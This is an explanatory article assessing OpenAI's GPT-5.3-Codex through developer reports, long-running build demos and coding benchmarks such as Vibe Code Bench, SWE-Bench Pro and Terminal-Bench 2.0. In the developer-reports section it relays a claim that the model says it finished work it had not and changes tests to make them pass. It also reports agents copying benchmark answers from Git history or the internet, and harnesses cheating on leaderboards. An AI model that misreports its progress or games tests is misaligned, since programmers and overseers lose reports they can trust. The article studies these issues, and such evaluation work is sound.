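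Developers' reports from February 2026 support parts of OpenAI's account. Shipper (2026), in *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6*, found the model warmer, faster and more willing to act without asking permission. Several posts that thezvi collected praise steering. Siqi Chen called instant redirection "so underrated", and a user named Vox liked being able to catch a wrong direction immediately instead of waiting for the run to finish. These reports are believable because users could see the effect for themselves, but they mainly praise the harness.

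The developers quoted by thezvi disagree about the model's judgment. Tobias Lins called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to push back on implementation plans, and said it wouldn't build until it had a solid reason for the approach. The user deepfates found it too eager to agree so that it could start building, and said it missed the big picture. Andrew Conner found it less likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to make hidden assumptions that derail later work. The user eternalist went back to GPT-5.2 at xhigh for any task likely to be ambiguous.

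Petr Baudis blamed the model's laziness for bad shortcuts. David Manheim found that it was somewhat lazier than Opus 4.6 but used far fewer tokens. The user lennx said it took instructions too literally and tended to over-engineer early on. Christopher Ehrlich, who was pleased with it overall, warned that it would still claim to have finished work it hadn't finished and would change tests to make them pass. If so, its progress updates could also be wrong, and a programmer who relied on them might not know when to step in.

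These posts are few and self-selected, and their writers had different tasks and habits. Many compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which is little evidence of whether it was easier to work with than GPT-5.2-Codex. Jeff Spaulding's post is more relevant to the updates' purpose. Spaulding wrote that the output was excellent but that the model used tools so oddly that its process was difficult to follow.

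## Building games and apps from scratch over days

The programmer in the payment example reads the updates and steps in when something looks wrong, but OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex could finish very large jobs with almost no direction. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said the model could build "highly functional complex games and apps from scratch over the course of days". It credited this to stronger coding, better visual design and compaction. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, said more broadly that current models can work autonomously "for hours or even days".

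### Two browser games

As a demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex build a racing game and a diving game for the browser. The model used a skill for making web games. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for one kind of task. OpenAI then kept the model working on the games over millions of tokens with preselected, generic follow-up prompts, such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game".

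The racing game was the second version of Voxel Velocity, a kart race in a world made of blocks. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) explains how Codex made the first version but doesn't name the model. The player chooses from eight tracks and eight characters, then races seven computer-controlled opponents over three laps. Drifting charges a boost that lasts 0.7, 1.1 or 1.5 seconds, and the player can collect and use eight items. In the diving game, Dive In, players explore reefs, collect fish and avoid hazards, according to Kundu's *GPT 5.3 Codex, OpenAI's new agentic coding model, helped create itself*.

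OpenAI says Codex built the first racing game from "just one initial user prompt", using more than 7 million tokens. Codex did the programming and testing, but much of the game's design came from that prompt. OpenAI's summary of it runs to about 200 words and includes rules as specific as a 1.2-second limit on how long an item can take away a driver's control. After that first prompt, Codex received more, picked at random from a list of ten.

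OpenAI gave less detail about the games that GPT-5.3-Codex made. Anyone could play them, but OpenAI did not publish the full logs, the cost, the number of attempts, how long the model worked on each game or how it chose which results to show. It also did not say whether the second racing game started from an empty folder or from the first version's code. If it started from that code, only the diving game is an example of building from scratch.

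The most important missing detail is the number of attempts. If OpenAI ran twenty projects and published the best two, the games would show what the model can do on a good run, but not how often it has one. thezvi remarked that OpenAI released far fewer words and benchmarks with this model than Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, which came with a 212-page system card.

### How "improve the game" can be enough

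The prompt "improve the game" doesn't specify what needs improving, so the agent finds out by running the game. OpenAI's *Develop Web Game* skill sets out a cycle in which the agent makes one small change, plays the game, pauses, looks at the result and adjusts the code.

To make this possible, the agent builds two functions into the game. One returns a short text description of the current state, such as the player's position, the nearby objects and the score. The other moves the game forward by a chosen amount of time, at 60 updates per simulated second. A script that comes with the skill presses keys or clicks the mouse, takes screenshots and collects the browser's error messages.

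Suppose the diving game has a bug where swimming into a fish removes it without adding to the player's catch. The agent runs the script with the right arrow key held down for 60 updates, or one second of game time. At the start, the text description puts the diver at position 100 and a fish at position 140, with a catch of 0. At the end, the diver is at 140 and the fish is gone, but the catch is still 0. The agent finds the code that removes the fish, adds a line that increases the catch, and reruns the same second of play, which now ends with a catch of 1.

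The skill requires the agent to check whole chains of events this way. For example, shooting an enemy should lower its health, and when its health reaches zero, the enemy should disappear and the score should change. The agent must also open the latest screenshots and confirm that everything that should be visible is there.

Over a long run, the agent also needs to remember what it is building. The skill instructs the agent to keep a notes file with the original prompt at the top, followed by unfinished tasks, known problems and suggestions for the next agent. The file is on disk, so compaction doesn't affect it. Even a prompt with no details can start a useful turn, because the agent can compare the game with the goal in its notes.

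OpenAI published one of the ten prompts it used for the first racing game, and nothing in it is specific to racing. The agent had to play the game, identify what was missing compared with "the original", add a few of those features and test each one by playing, fixing any bugs first.

Follow-up prompts also help when an agent stops too early. The security company Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking challenges before its release. According to OpenAI, when the model stopped without solving a challenge, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. Irregular then resumed the session so that the model would continue. A generic prompt such as "improve the game" can also keep an agent working.

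OpenAI has kept the method for later models. *Browser games*, its guide for Codex users, describes how the agent turns a brief into a plan, then plays the game in a live browser and adjusts the controls, timing and interface.

### Faults the agent doesn't find

In this cycle, the agent can fix only the faults it notices in the text description, the screenshots or the error messages. The first racing game's prompt asked for a music loop on every track. GPT-5.3-Codex can't take sound as input, so it could check that the game loads a music file but not how the music sounds. Moving the game forward in fixed steps can also hide slowness, because a game that stutters badly on an ordinary laptop may still give the right result after 60 updates.

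Some faults don't break any rule. A racing game's laps, items and scores can all work correctly, but the game will still be dull if the computer-controlled drivers are so slow that the player always wins. The agent might notice this, but it would need a standard for how hard a race should be. It also writes the text description it later uses for testing, so if it misunderstands the design, the mistake can end up in both the game and the test.

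Codex can miss even an obvious visual fault. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, describes a game that Codex built in August 2026 with a later OpenAI model. Each raccoon had an eyeball so large that it floated over the animal's head as a giant black sphere. Codex reviewed screenshots during the 52-minute run but didn't catch the problem. Willison asked, "Why do the raccoons have huge black spheres on them?" and then wrote, "Fix it". With only those prompts, Codex repaired the game.

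"Fix it" is as generic as OpenAI's "fix the bug", but here it came after a person had pointed out the bug. GPT-5.3-Codex is older than the model Willison used, and there is no reason to think it was better at noticing such bugs.

In Analytics Vidhya's *Is OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex Worth the Hype?* (2026), a reviewer asked GPT-5.3-Codex for a web page that draws objects from typed phrases such as "3 trees". By the third version, the page could draw several objects, but it behaved inconsistently, and typing "cone" changed nothing. The reviewer found the result weak and thought it took longer than expected. An automatic test could catch the "cone" fault by typing each supported word and comparing the scene before and after. The trial is one person's attempt at one small program, so it is weak evidence of how often the model fails.

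### Default choices on a landing page

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex makes better everyday websites than GPT-5.2-Codex when the prompt is short or vague. It asked both models to build landing pages, the pages that introduce a product to new visitors, and showed the results side by side.

OpenAI pointed to two differences. GPT-5.3-Codex showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price, while its predecessor showed the yearly total. For example, if a product costs $10 a month, or $96 for a year paid in advance, GPT-5.3-Codex's approach would show the yearly plan as $8 a month, which a visitor can easily compare with $10. GPT-5.3-Codex also made a rotating display of three customer quotes, while the older model gave only one.

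This comparison illustrates what OpenAI means by sensible defaults, but OpenAI chose and judged the examples itself. A proper test would use many prompts and ask people to choose between the pages without knowing which model made each one. More default content also gives the owner more to check. If the three quotes are made-up placeholders, the owner has to replace them before the page goes live.

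### Runs of 25 hours and more

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026), on OpenAI's developer site, describes a long run in more detail. Choi gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty project folder and full access, and asked it to build a design tool, a program for drawing and arranging the screens of an app. The agent ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours at xhigh reasoning effort, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

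The finished tool could edit shapes, text and images, manage layers, restore earlier versions and hold comments. It synced edits across browser tabs and could export a design as web page code. Choi called it real and testable but "not perfect or production-ready".

The human part came mostly before the run, in four files that the agent could reread at any time.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Goals, things to leave out, firm limits and a definition of "done" |
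| Plan | Milestones, with tests and commands for checking each one |
| Implement | Working rules, such as keeping each change small |
| Documentation | Current status, past decisions and known problems |

Choi's first prompt told Codex to treat the specification as complete and write a milestone plan from it. After each milestone, the agent ran the project's checks, and the plan required it to fix any failure before moving on. The cycle was the same as in the games, but the goals were far more specific. Choi considered these files the most important technique in the run because they kept the agent from drifting and gave it a stable definition of success. The account doesn't include how long Choi took to prepare them.

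At roughly 10 tokens per line, 30,000 lines of code come to about 300,000 tokens, or 2% of the 13 million. The rest would cover reading, thinking, testing and rewriting. At the agent's average of 520,000 tokens per hour, the first racing game's 7 million tokens would take about 13 hours, so "millions of tokens" can mean less than a day of work.

Choi's run is better evidence for the claim than the two games, because Choi published the project's files and gave the running time. But it is a single run by an OpenAI employee who chose the task, and the account doesn't include an outside test of the finished tool.

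GPT-5.3-Codex did useful work over an even longer stretch when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used early access to look for unknown security flaws in software. According to OpenAI, CAISI saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks and finding new results after 50 million or more unique tokens and tens of hours of analysis. That many tokens would fill the context window at least 125 times, so the work continued through many compactions.

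This is good evidence that the model can keep making progress after the first few compactions. It applies less directly to building an app, because an app's later code has to fit its earlier code, while a security flaw found in the thirtieth hour is useful even if the agent has forgotten most of the third hour. OpenAI's short report also doesn't give the number of runs, how often they produced nothing, or how much CAISI's security experts guided the model.

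OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it did not have robust evaluations of "long-range autonomy" and relied on substitutes such as the command-line test Terminal-Bench. So when OpenAI advertised building over days, it had examples of such work but no established test of it. A long run also doesn't show that a task was hard, since an agent can spend hours on something a skilled person would finish quickly.

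### Vibe Code Bench

The most detailed independent test of how well GPT-5.3-Codex builds an application from scratch is *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI. Each model gets a plain-language description of a web application, less than a page long, and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build a working version. It can use a command line, a browser, a database, a test version of the Stripe payment service and a dummy email server. Nobody answers questions or sends follow-up prompts.

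One of the applications is Zeeter, a site for short messages. Users must be able to sign up, post, follow other people, like and comment on messages, and search. Vals AI starts the finished site, and a separate AI agent clicks through it as a user would. Each application has 20 to 60 tests with several steps each, and a test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the percentage of its tests that pass, and the model's overall score is the average across applications.

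GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.77% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The table compares it with other models of the time and two later ones. All the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, not in Codex.

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% | $4.15 | 32 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | $17.75 | 1 h 23 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 min |
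| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 1 h 16 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | $10.69 | 1 h 26 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 min |

The gain of 24 points over GPT-5.2-Codex overstates the improvement, because the older model ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.3-Codex at xhigh. GPT-5.2 is a fairer comparison because it also ran at xhigh. GPT-5.3-Codex beat it by 8 points with 36% fewer tokens and at two-thirds of the cost, which supports OpenAI's claim that the new model needs fewer tokens, at least compared with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4 points, a small margin for a test of 50 applications, and Opus finished in less than a third of the time.

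Many of the applications GPT-5.3-Codex built passed nearly all their tests, and many others passed almost none. Its score of 62% doesn't mean that 62% of the applications worked. A single fault can make an application fail almost every test. If nobody can log in to Zeeter, every test that needs an account fails, even if the rest of the site works.

The model scored 82% on the 23 easy applications, 58% on the 19 of medium difficulty and 13% on the 8 hard ones. It also did worse on applications that relied on outside services, scoring 71% on those that needed neither payments nor email but 30% on the seven that needed both. The online shop from the earlier examples would probably need both.

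The benchmark also offers some support for the cycle of playing and repairing. Across 16 models, those that opened their own application in the browser more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Better models may test more, so this doesn't prove that testing caused the higher scores. Missing features accounted for almost half of the failures in applications that started. Asking the model to use the application and look for what was missing might have caught some of them, but the benchmark doesn't allow follow-up prompts.

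The automatic grading is reasonably reliable. On 18 applications, the AI grader agreed with human testers on about 86% of the steps, while the testers agreed with each other on 89% to 94%. The grader checks only whether the features work, so an application could get full marks even if its code is insecure and other programmers can't follow it.

The choice of harness affects the results too. Vals AI tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in both OpenHands and Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 67% in OpenHands but 48% in Codex, and GPT-5.5 scored 70% and 58%. Both models also finished much sooner in Codex, so they may have stopped before the work was complete. Vals AI lists no result for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, OpenAI's own product, where its score could have been quite different.

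Vibe Code Bench tests building applications from scratch, but not over days. GPT-5.3-Codex took an average of 76 minutes per application, compared with 25 hours for Choi's design tool. It used 3.93 million tokens at an average of about $3 per million. At that rate, Choi's run would have cost about $39, though Choi and Vals AI may count tokens differently.

Researchers at Replit, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere made a second benchmark, *ViBench*, that also tests models on building complete web applications. Its tasks come from records of real use across 15 applications. Vals AI used language models to generate the first ideas for its benchmark and had professionals review the specifications, so the two benchmarks may favor different kinds of work.

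By 11 November 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had fallen to 63rd of the 129 entries on Vibe Code Bench. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.77%. Much cheaper models had also passed GPT-5.3-Codex, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 84.7% in about 15 minutes per application, at a cost of 41 cents.

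## Coding benchmarks: repository repair and terminal work

Vibe Code Bench starts each model with an empty folder, but much professional programming involves changing existing software. At launch, OpenAI reported scores on three benchmarks closer to that work. SWE-Bench Pro tests models on changes to existing projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 on command-line work, and SWE-Lancer on paid freelance jobs. OpenAI ran all three models in its comparison at xhigh reasoning effort.

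| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.3-Codex has the top score on all three benchmarks. It leads GPT-5.2-Codex by 13.3 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 0.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the test that most resembles maintaining a large project.

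### SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real projects

The data company Scale AI made SWE-Bench Pro from the histories of real software repositories, which store a project's code and its past versions. In each task, the model gets a repository as it stood before a past change, along with a description of what the change should do, and has to edit the code to match. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization.

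Two groups of tests then grade the result. One group checks the new behavior and fails on the old code. The other group passed before the change and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The model does not have access to the new tests, and it fails the whole task if any test in either group fails.

In the shop example, the agent could read the failing test and see that the total should be $18. If that repair were a SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent would get only a description, such as "the discount should apply to every item", and hidden tests would check several orders. The agent would get no credit if it fixed the two-item order but got a three-item order wrong.

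A score of 56.8% corresponds to about 415 of the 731 tasks, and 56.4% to about 412. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore solved about three more tasks than its predecessor. The standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if Scale AI had picked a different 731 tasks of the same kind, is much larger than that:

√(0.568 × 0.432 ÷ 731) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

Both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more precise than you would expect from this figure, but still not precise enough to show which model is better. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex solved 52 tasks that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 49 that GPT-5.3-Codex failed. That is a gap of 3, but with 101 tasks that only one model solved, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 in either direction.

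Scores also change when the same model repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same type. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

The 0.4-point gain is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex is better at repairing projects than GPT-5.2-Codex. Its lead of 1.2 points over GPT-5.2, about nine tasks, is also too small to mean much. OpenAI called the result state of the art, which may have been technically true at the time. The claim that the model used fewer tokens to reach its score matters more to a programmer choosing between these models.

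A chart by the software company Quesma (2026) lists Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, as 53.4%. That is 3.4 points, or about 25 tasks, below OpenAI's model, but each company tested its own model in its own setup. The same chart lists 59.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex with a code-search tool from the company Morph. If Morph's figure is right, adding the search tool led to about 17 more solved tasks, while moving to the new model led to three more.

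CAIS ran models in the same harness, Terminus 2, which gives them only a command line. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's own figure. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2 and 54.7% in Codex, both below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. So Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.4 in the companies' own figures but led it by 6 points in Terminus 2. If GPT-5.3-Codex depends on Codex to a similar degree, its lead over Opus 4.6 on this test could disappear too.

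GPT-5.3-Codex ranked first of 22 models on a small leaderboard, CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026), which gives each model three attempts at 151 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Running in the Codex harness at xhigh reasoning effort, it solved 37.7% of them at least once. Three attempts should raise the score above the single-attempt figure of 56.8%, so this subset or setup must be much harder, and the ranking is more informative than the percentage.

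### SWE-Lancer: freelance jobs

OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from freelance jobs on Upwork in which the expense-software company Expensify had paid programmers to fix bugs and add features. In the individual contributor (IC) part, the model receives the job description and Expensify's code and must produce a working change. Professional engineers wrote the tests, which operate the finished app much as a user would. The public portion of the benchmark is called "Diamond".

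The original public set had 237 of these coding jobs. If OpenAI used all of them, GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 13 more than GPT-5.2-Codex, a gain of 5.4 points. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 3.8 points, so the gain is only somewhat larger than typical noise. OpenAI both made the test and reported the scores.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0: work on the command line

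Terminal-Bench is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each run in its own Docker container, an isolated environment with the necessary files and programs already installed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists 26 of the tasks under software engineering and the rest under 15 other categories, including system administration, security and scientific computing. It rates 4 tasks as easy, 55 as medium and 30 as hard.

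The agent receives a written instruction, a command line and a time limit. In one task, it must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent can't see. The tests check only the final state of the container. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that grading is all or nothing. A 140 MB classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 would therefore score zero.

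OpenAI's 13.3-point gain over GPT-5.2-Codex amounts to about 12 of the 89 tasks. If each model's score came from a single independent run, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.8 points, or roughly half the gain. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks. OpenAI also probably averaged several runs, since GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 77.3% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 89.

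An outside test found a similar improvement over GPT-5.2. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which ran every model in Terminus 2, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 51.7%. This 12-point gap is a little smaller than the 15-point gap OpenAI reported, and both scores are more than 10 points below OpenAI's.

### The same model in different harnesses

Anthropic reported 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 points below GPT-5.3-Codex. *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4* says the two scores aren't directly comparable because Anthropic tested with Terminus 2 and OpenAI with Codex.

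The public leaderboard allows a fairer comparison, since some teams submitted both models in the same harness. Each full entry consists of five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, 445 in all. On 27 February, simonw loaded the raw results into a database (*Terminal Bench 2.0*, 2026). The table shows the share of the 445 attempts that passed, along with the Vals AI scores.

| Harness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead of GPT-5.3-Codex |
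|---|---|---|---|
| Droid | 77.3% | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Mux | 68.5% | 66.5% | 2.0 points |
| Terminus 2 | 64.7% | 62.9% | 1.8 points |
| Terminus 2, run by Vals AI | 64.0% | 58.4% | 5.6 points |

GPT-5.3-Codex led Opus 4.6 by 2 to 7 points in all four comparisons, less than the 12-point gap between the companies' published scores. Two of the leads are small enough to be noise. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably somewhat better at this kind of work, but most of that 12-point gap came from something other than the model.

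GPT-5.3-Codex's scores ranged from 64.7% in the Terminus 2 harness to 78.4% in the SageAgent harness, according to Snorkel AI. That difference of almost 14 points is about as large as the improvement OpenAI reported over GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex passed slightly more attempts in the Deep Agents harness (293 of 445) than GPT-5.3-Codex did in Terminus 2 (288).

A harness can also improve while the model stays the same. Mux with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 68.5% in February, but Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a later copy of the leaderboard, lists it at 74.6%. Mux's developers presumably changed the harness or its settings and resubmitted it.

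Time limits explain part of the spread. In simonw's data, GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time in 92 attempts with Terminus 2 but only 29 with Droid. Terminus 2 has no special editing tool, so the model has to change files by typing commands. That may be slower for a model that OpenAI trained on its own patch format. With the Simple Codex harness, the model ran out of time in 90 attempts, almost as many as with Terminus 2, but still passed 332 of the 445. The benchmark grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, so an agent that produces a working version early can still pass.

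In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models in both the Codex and Terminus 2 harnesses on a repaired version of the benchmark. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex therefore mostly helped these models finish sooner. A programmer who can leave an agent running overnight would gain less from Codex than the standard scores suggest.

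In the Vals AI runs, GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and some of that lead may come from running out of time less often. It averaged 8 minutes 26 seconds per task, compared with 14 minutes 58 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 17 minutes 8 seconds for GPT-5.4. It also cost less, at 35 cents per task compared with $1.14 for Opus 4.6 and 51 cents for GPT-5.4.

Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the setup with the most computing resources scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the one with the least, which is a larger gap than some of the leads in the table.

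A company's own harness doesn't always help its model. Vals AI found that GPT-5.4 did worse in Codex than in OpenHands when building whole applications, and the SWE-rebench leaderboard shows a smaller drop of the same kind, from 62.8% in SWE-rebench's own harness to 58.3% in Codex. Products such as Codex are designed for use with a person present, so they may ask a question or wait for confirmation, which can end an automated run before the agent has changed any code.

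### SWE-rebench: recent problems in one harness

SWE-rebench also tests repairs to real projects, but it keeps adding new problems from active repositories and runs all models in one fixed harness. In *SWE-rebench*, Nebius, the cloud company behind the benchmark, describes these as ways to limit contamination, where a model's training data includes the tasks or their answers, and to separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's. The February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 repositories. GPT-5.3-Codex has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, so its training data shouldn't contain solutions to these problems.

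The table gives results from SWE-rebench (2026), which tested GPT-5.3-Codex both at xhigh and with no effort level listed.

| Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | $1.12 | 1.30 million |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 64.4% | $0.62 | 1.01 million |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 62.8% | $0.63 | 0.77 million |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | 58.6% | $0.89 | 1.77 million |
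| GPT-5.3-Codex, no level listed | 58.2% | $0.40 | 0.68 million |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.8% | $0.42 | 0.73 million |

GPT-5.3-Codex, with no effort level listed, scored 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of less than one problem. The two models were also nearly tied on SWE-Bench Pro. More surprisingly, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 6 points lower than GPT-5.2, the general model whose abilities OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had absorbed.

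However, those 6 points amount to only three or four problems. SWE-rebench reports standard errors of about 1 to 2 points for these models, but errors that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs. With 57 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 6.5 points, so a different month's problems could easily change the ranking. The harness also limits every model to 128,000 tokens of context, less than a third of what GPT-5.3-Codex can use.

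The token counts are more informative because the differences are large. At the unlisted setting, GPT-5.3-Codex used 7% fewer tokens than GPT-5.2-Codex and 33% fewer than GPT-5.2 at medium. This supports OpenAI's efficiency claim, although the saving over GPT-5.2-Codex, its direct predecessor, is small.

The xhigh setting used 2.6 times as many tokens as the unlisted one and cost more than twice as much, but raised the success rate by only 0.4 points. However, the model solved 70.2% of the problems at least once in five attempts at xhigh, compared with 62.5% at the other setting. The extra thinking seems to have let it solve some harder problems sometimes, but not reliably. For a programmer who runs each job once, these results support OpenAI's advice to use medium for ordinary work.

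GPT-5.3-Codex does well on other independent tests but doesn't dominate them. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, agents answer questions about how a large codebase works. GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex scored 32.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 33.3, and Scale gives them the same rank. Vals AI ranks GPT-5.3-Codex second of 45 models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and third of 95 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. It ranks the model fifth of 55 on SWE-bench, which requires working inside an existing project.

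### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI left SWE-bench Verified out of the launch results for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had published the benchmark in 2024 as a set of 500 expert-checked problems from 12 Python projects. Eighteen days after the launch, OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting the benchmark too, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

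One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its older model o3 couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that names the function something else will fail.

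Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these flawed problems and solved the rest would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left only 2.7 points for honest improvement.

The other reason was contamination. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short fragment of one problem description, the model reproduced the original programmers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled details of problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't include, which it seemed to remember from the project's later release notes.

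OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its checks found rarer and milder contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit, done with help from Claude, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task requires letting invited users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task has tests that require a wrong answer. The value 3 isn't in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so a check for "is not one of" should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false.

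OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion, that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates OpenAI's audit to 8 July 2026, five months after the company used the benchmark to advertise GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Reviewers using AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

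Overly strict tests and incomplete task descriptions lower scores, while lenient tests raise them, so 56.8% could be too high or too low. The comparison with GPT-5.2-Codex is more reliable because both models were tested on the same flawed tasks. If 30% of the tasks don't measure ability, about 510 useful ones remain, and the standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 2.2.

If GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor did equally well on the broken tasks, the gain on the sound ones would be 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.6 points. The gain on the sound tasks could be much larger only if GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on the broken ones, and there is no evidence that it did.

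Agents can also look up the answer instead of working it out. CAIS observed that an agent with a command line could find the original fix in the project's Git history or download the repaired version from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's sites in its own runs, but warned that other versions of the benchmark may still allow these shortcuts.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has comparable faults. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, even though people and language models had checked them before release. One task required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but its instructions omitted this requirement. In 12 of the 28, something such as a software package or website had changed since release.

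The repairs changed pass rates substantially on some tasks. On two tasks that involve writing one file that works in two programming languages, agents' pass rates rose from 5% to 80% and from 5% to 67%. On another task, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% because the broken version had accepted wrong answers.

The overall ranking changed much less. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical order. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but no combination moved more than three places. OpenAI's score of 77.3% therefore isn't comparable with scores on the repaired version, but GPT-5.3-Codex's advantage over GPT-5.2 is probably real.

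Some leaderboard entries involved cheating. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company hid encrypted solutions in its agent and that another uploaded the tests with its harness, which it called an accident. A third harness, ForgeCode, sometimes downloaded solutions from the internet. In Codesota's copy of the leaderboard, ForgeCode with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8%, above every entry for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the best score for Opus 4.6 with any other harness was 75.3%. The Terminal-Bench team didn't name any of the harnesses in the comparison table above as having cheated.

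### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a sound test can pass code that a project wouldn't want. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI agents' abilities, asked experienced maintainers to judge AI-written changes as they would any other contribution. Maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept, into a project. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions.

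METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions.

In the shop's discount repair, for example, an agent could pass the tests by copying the discount calculation into a second place. The total would be right, but the next programmer to change the discount would have to find and edit both copies. A maintainer would probably ask for one shared function instead.

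METR doesn't consider its result evidence of a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, but these agents had only one attempt. In Codex, a programmer could reply "put this in one place", and the agent might fix it in a minute. The result therefore applies more to unattended work than to work that someone reviews.

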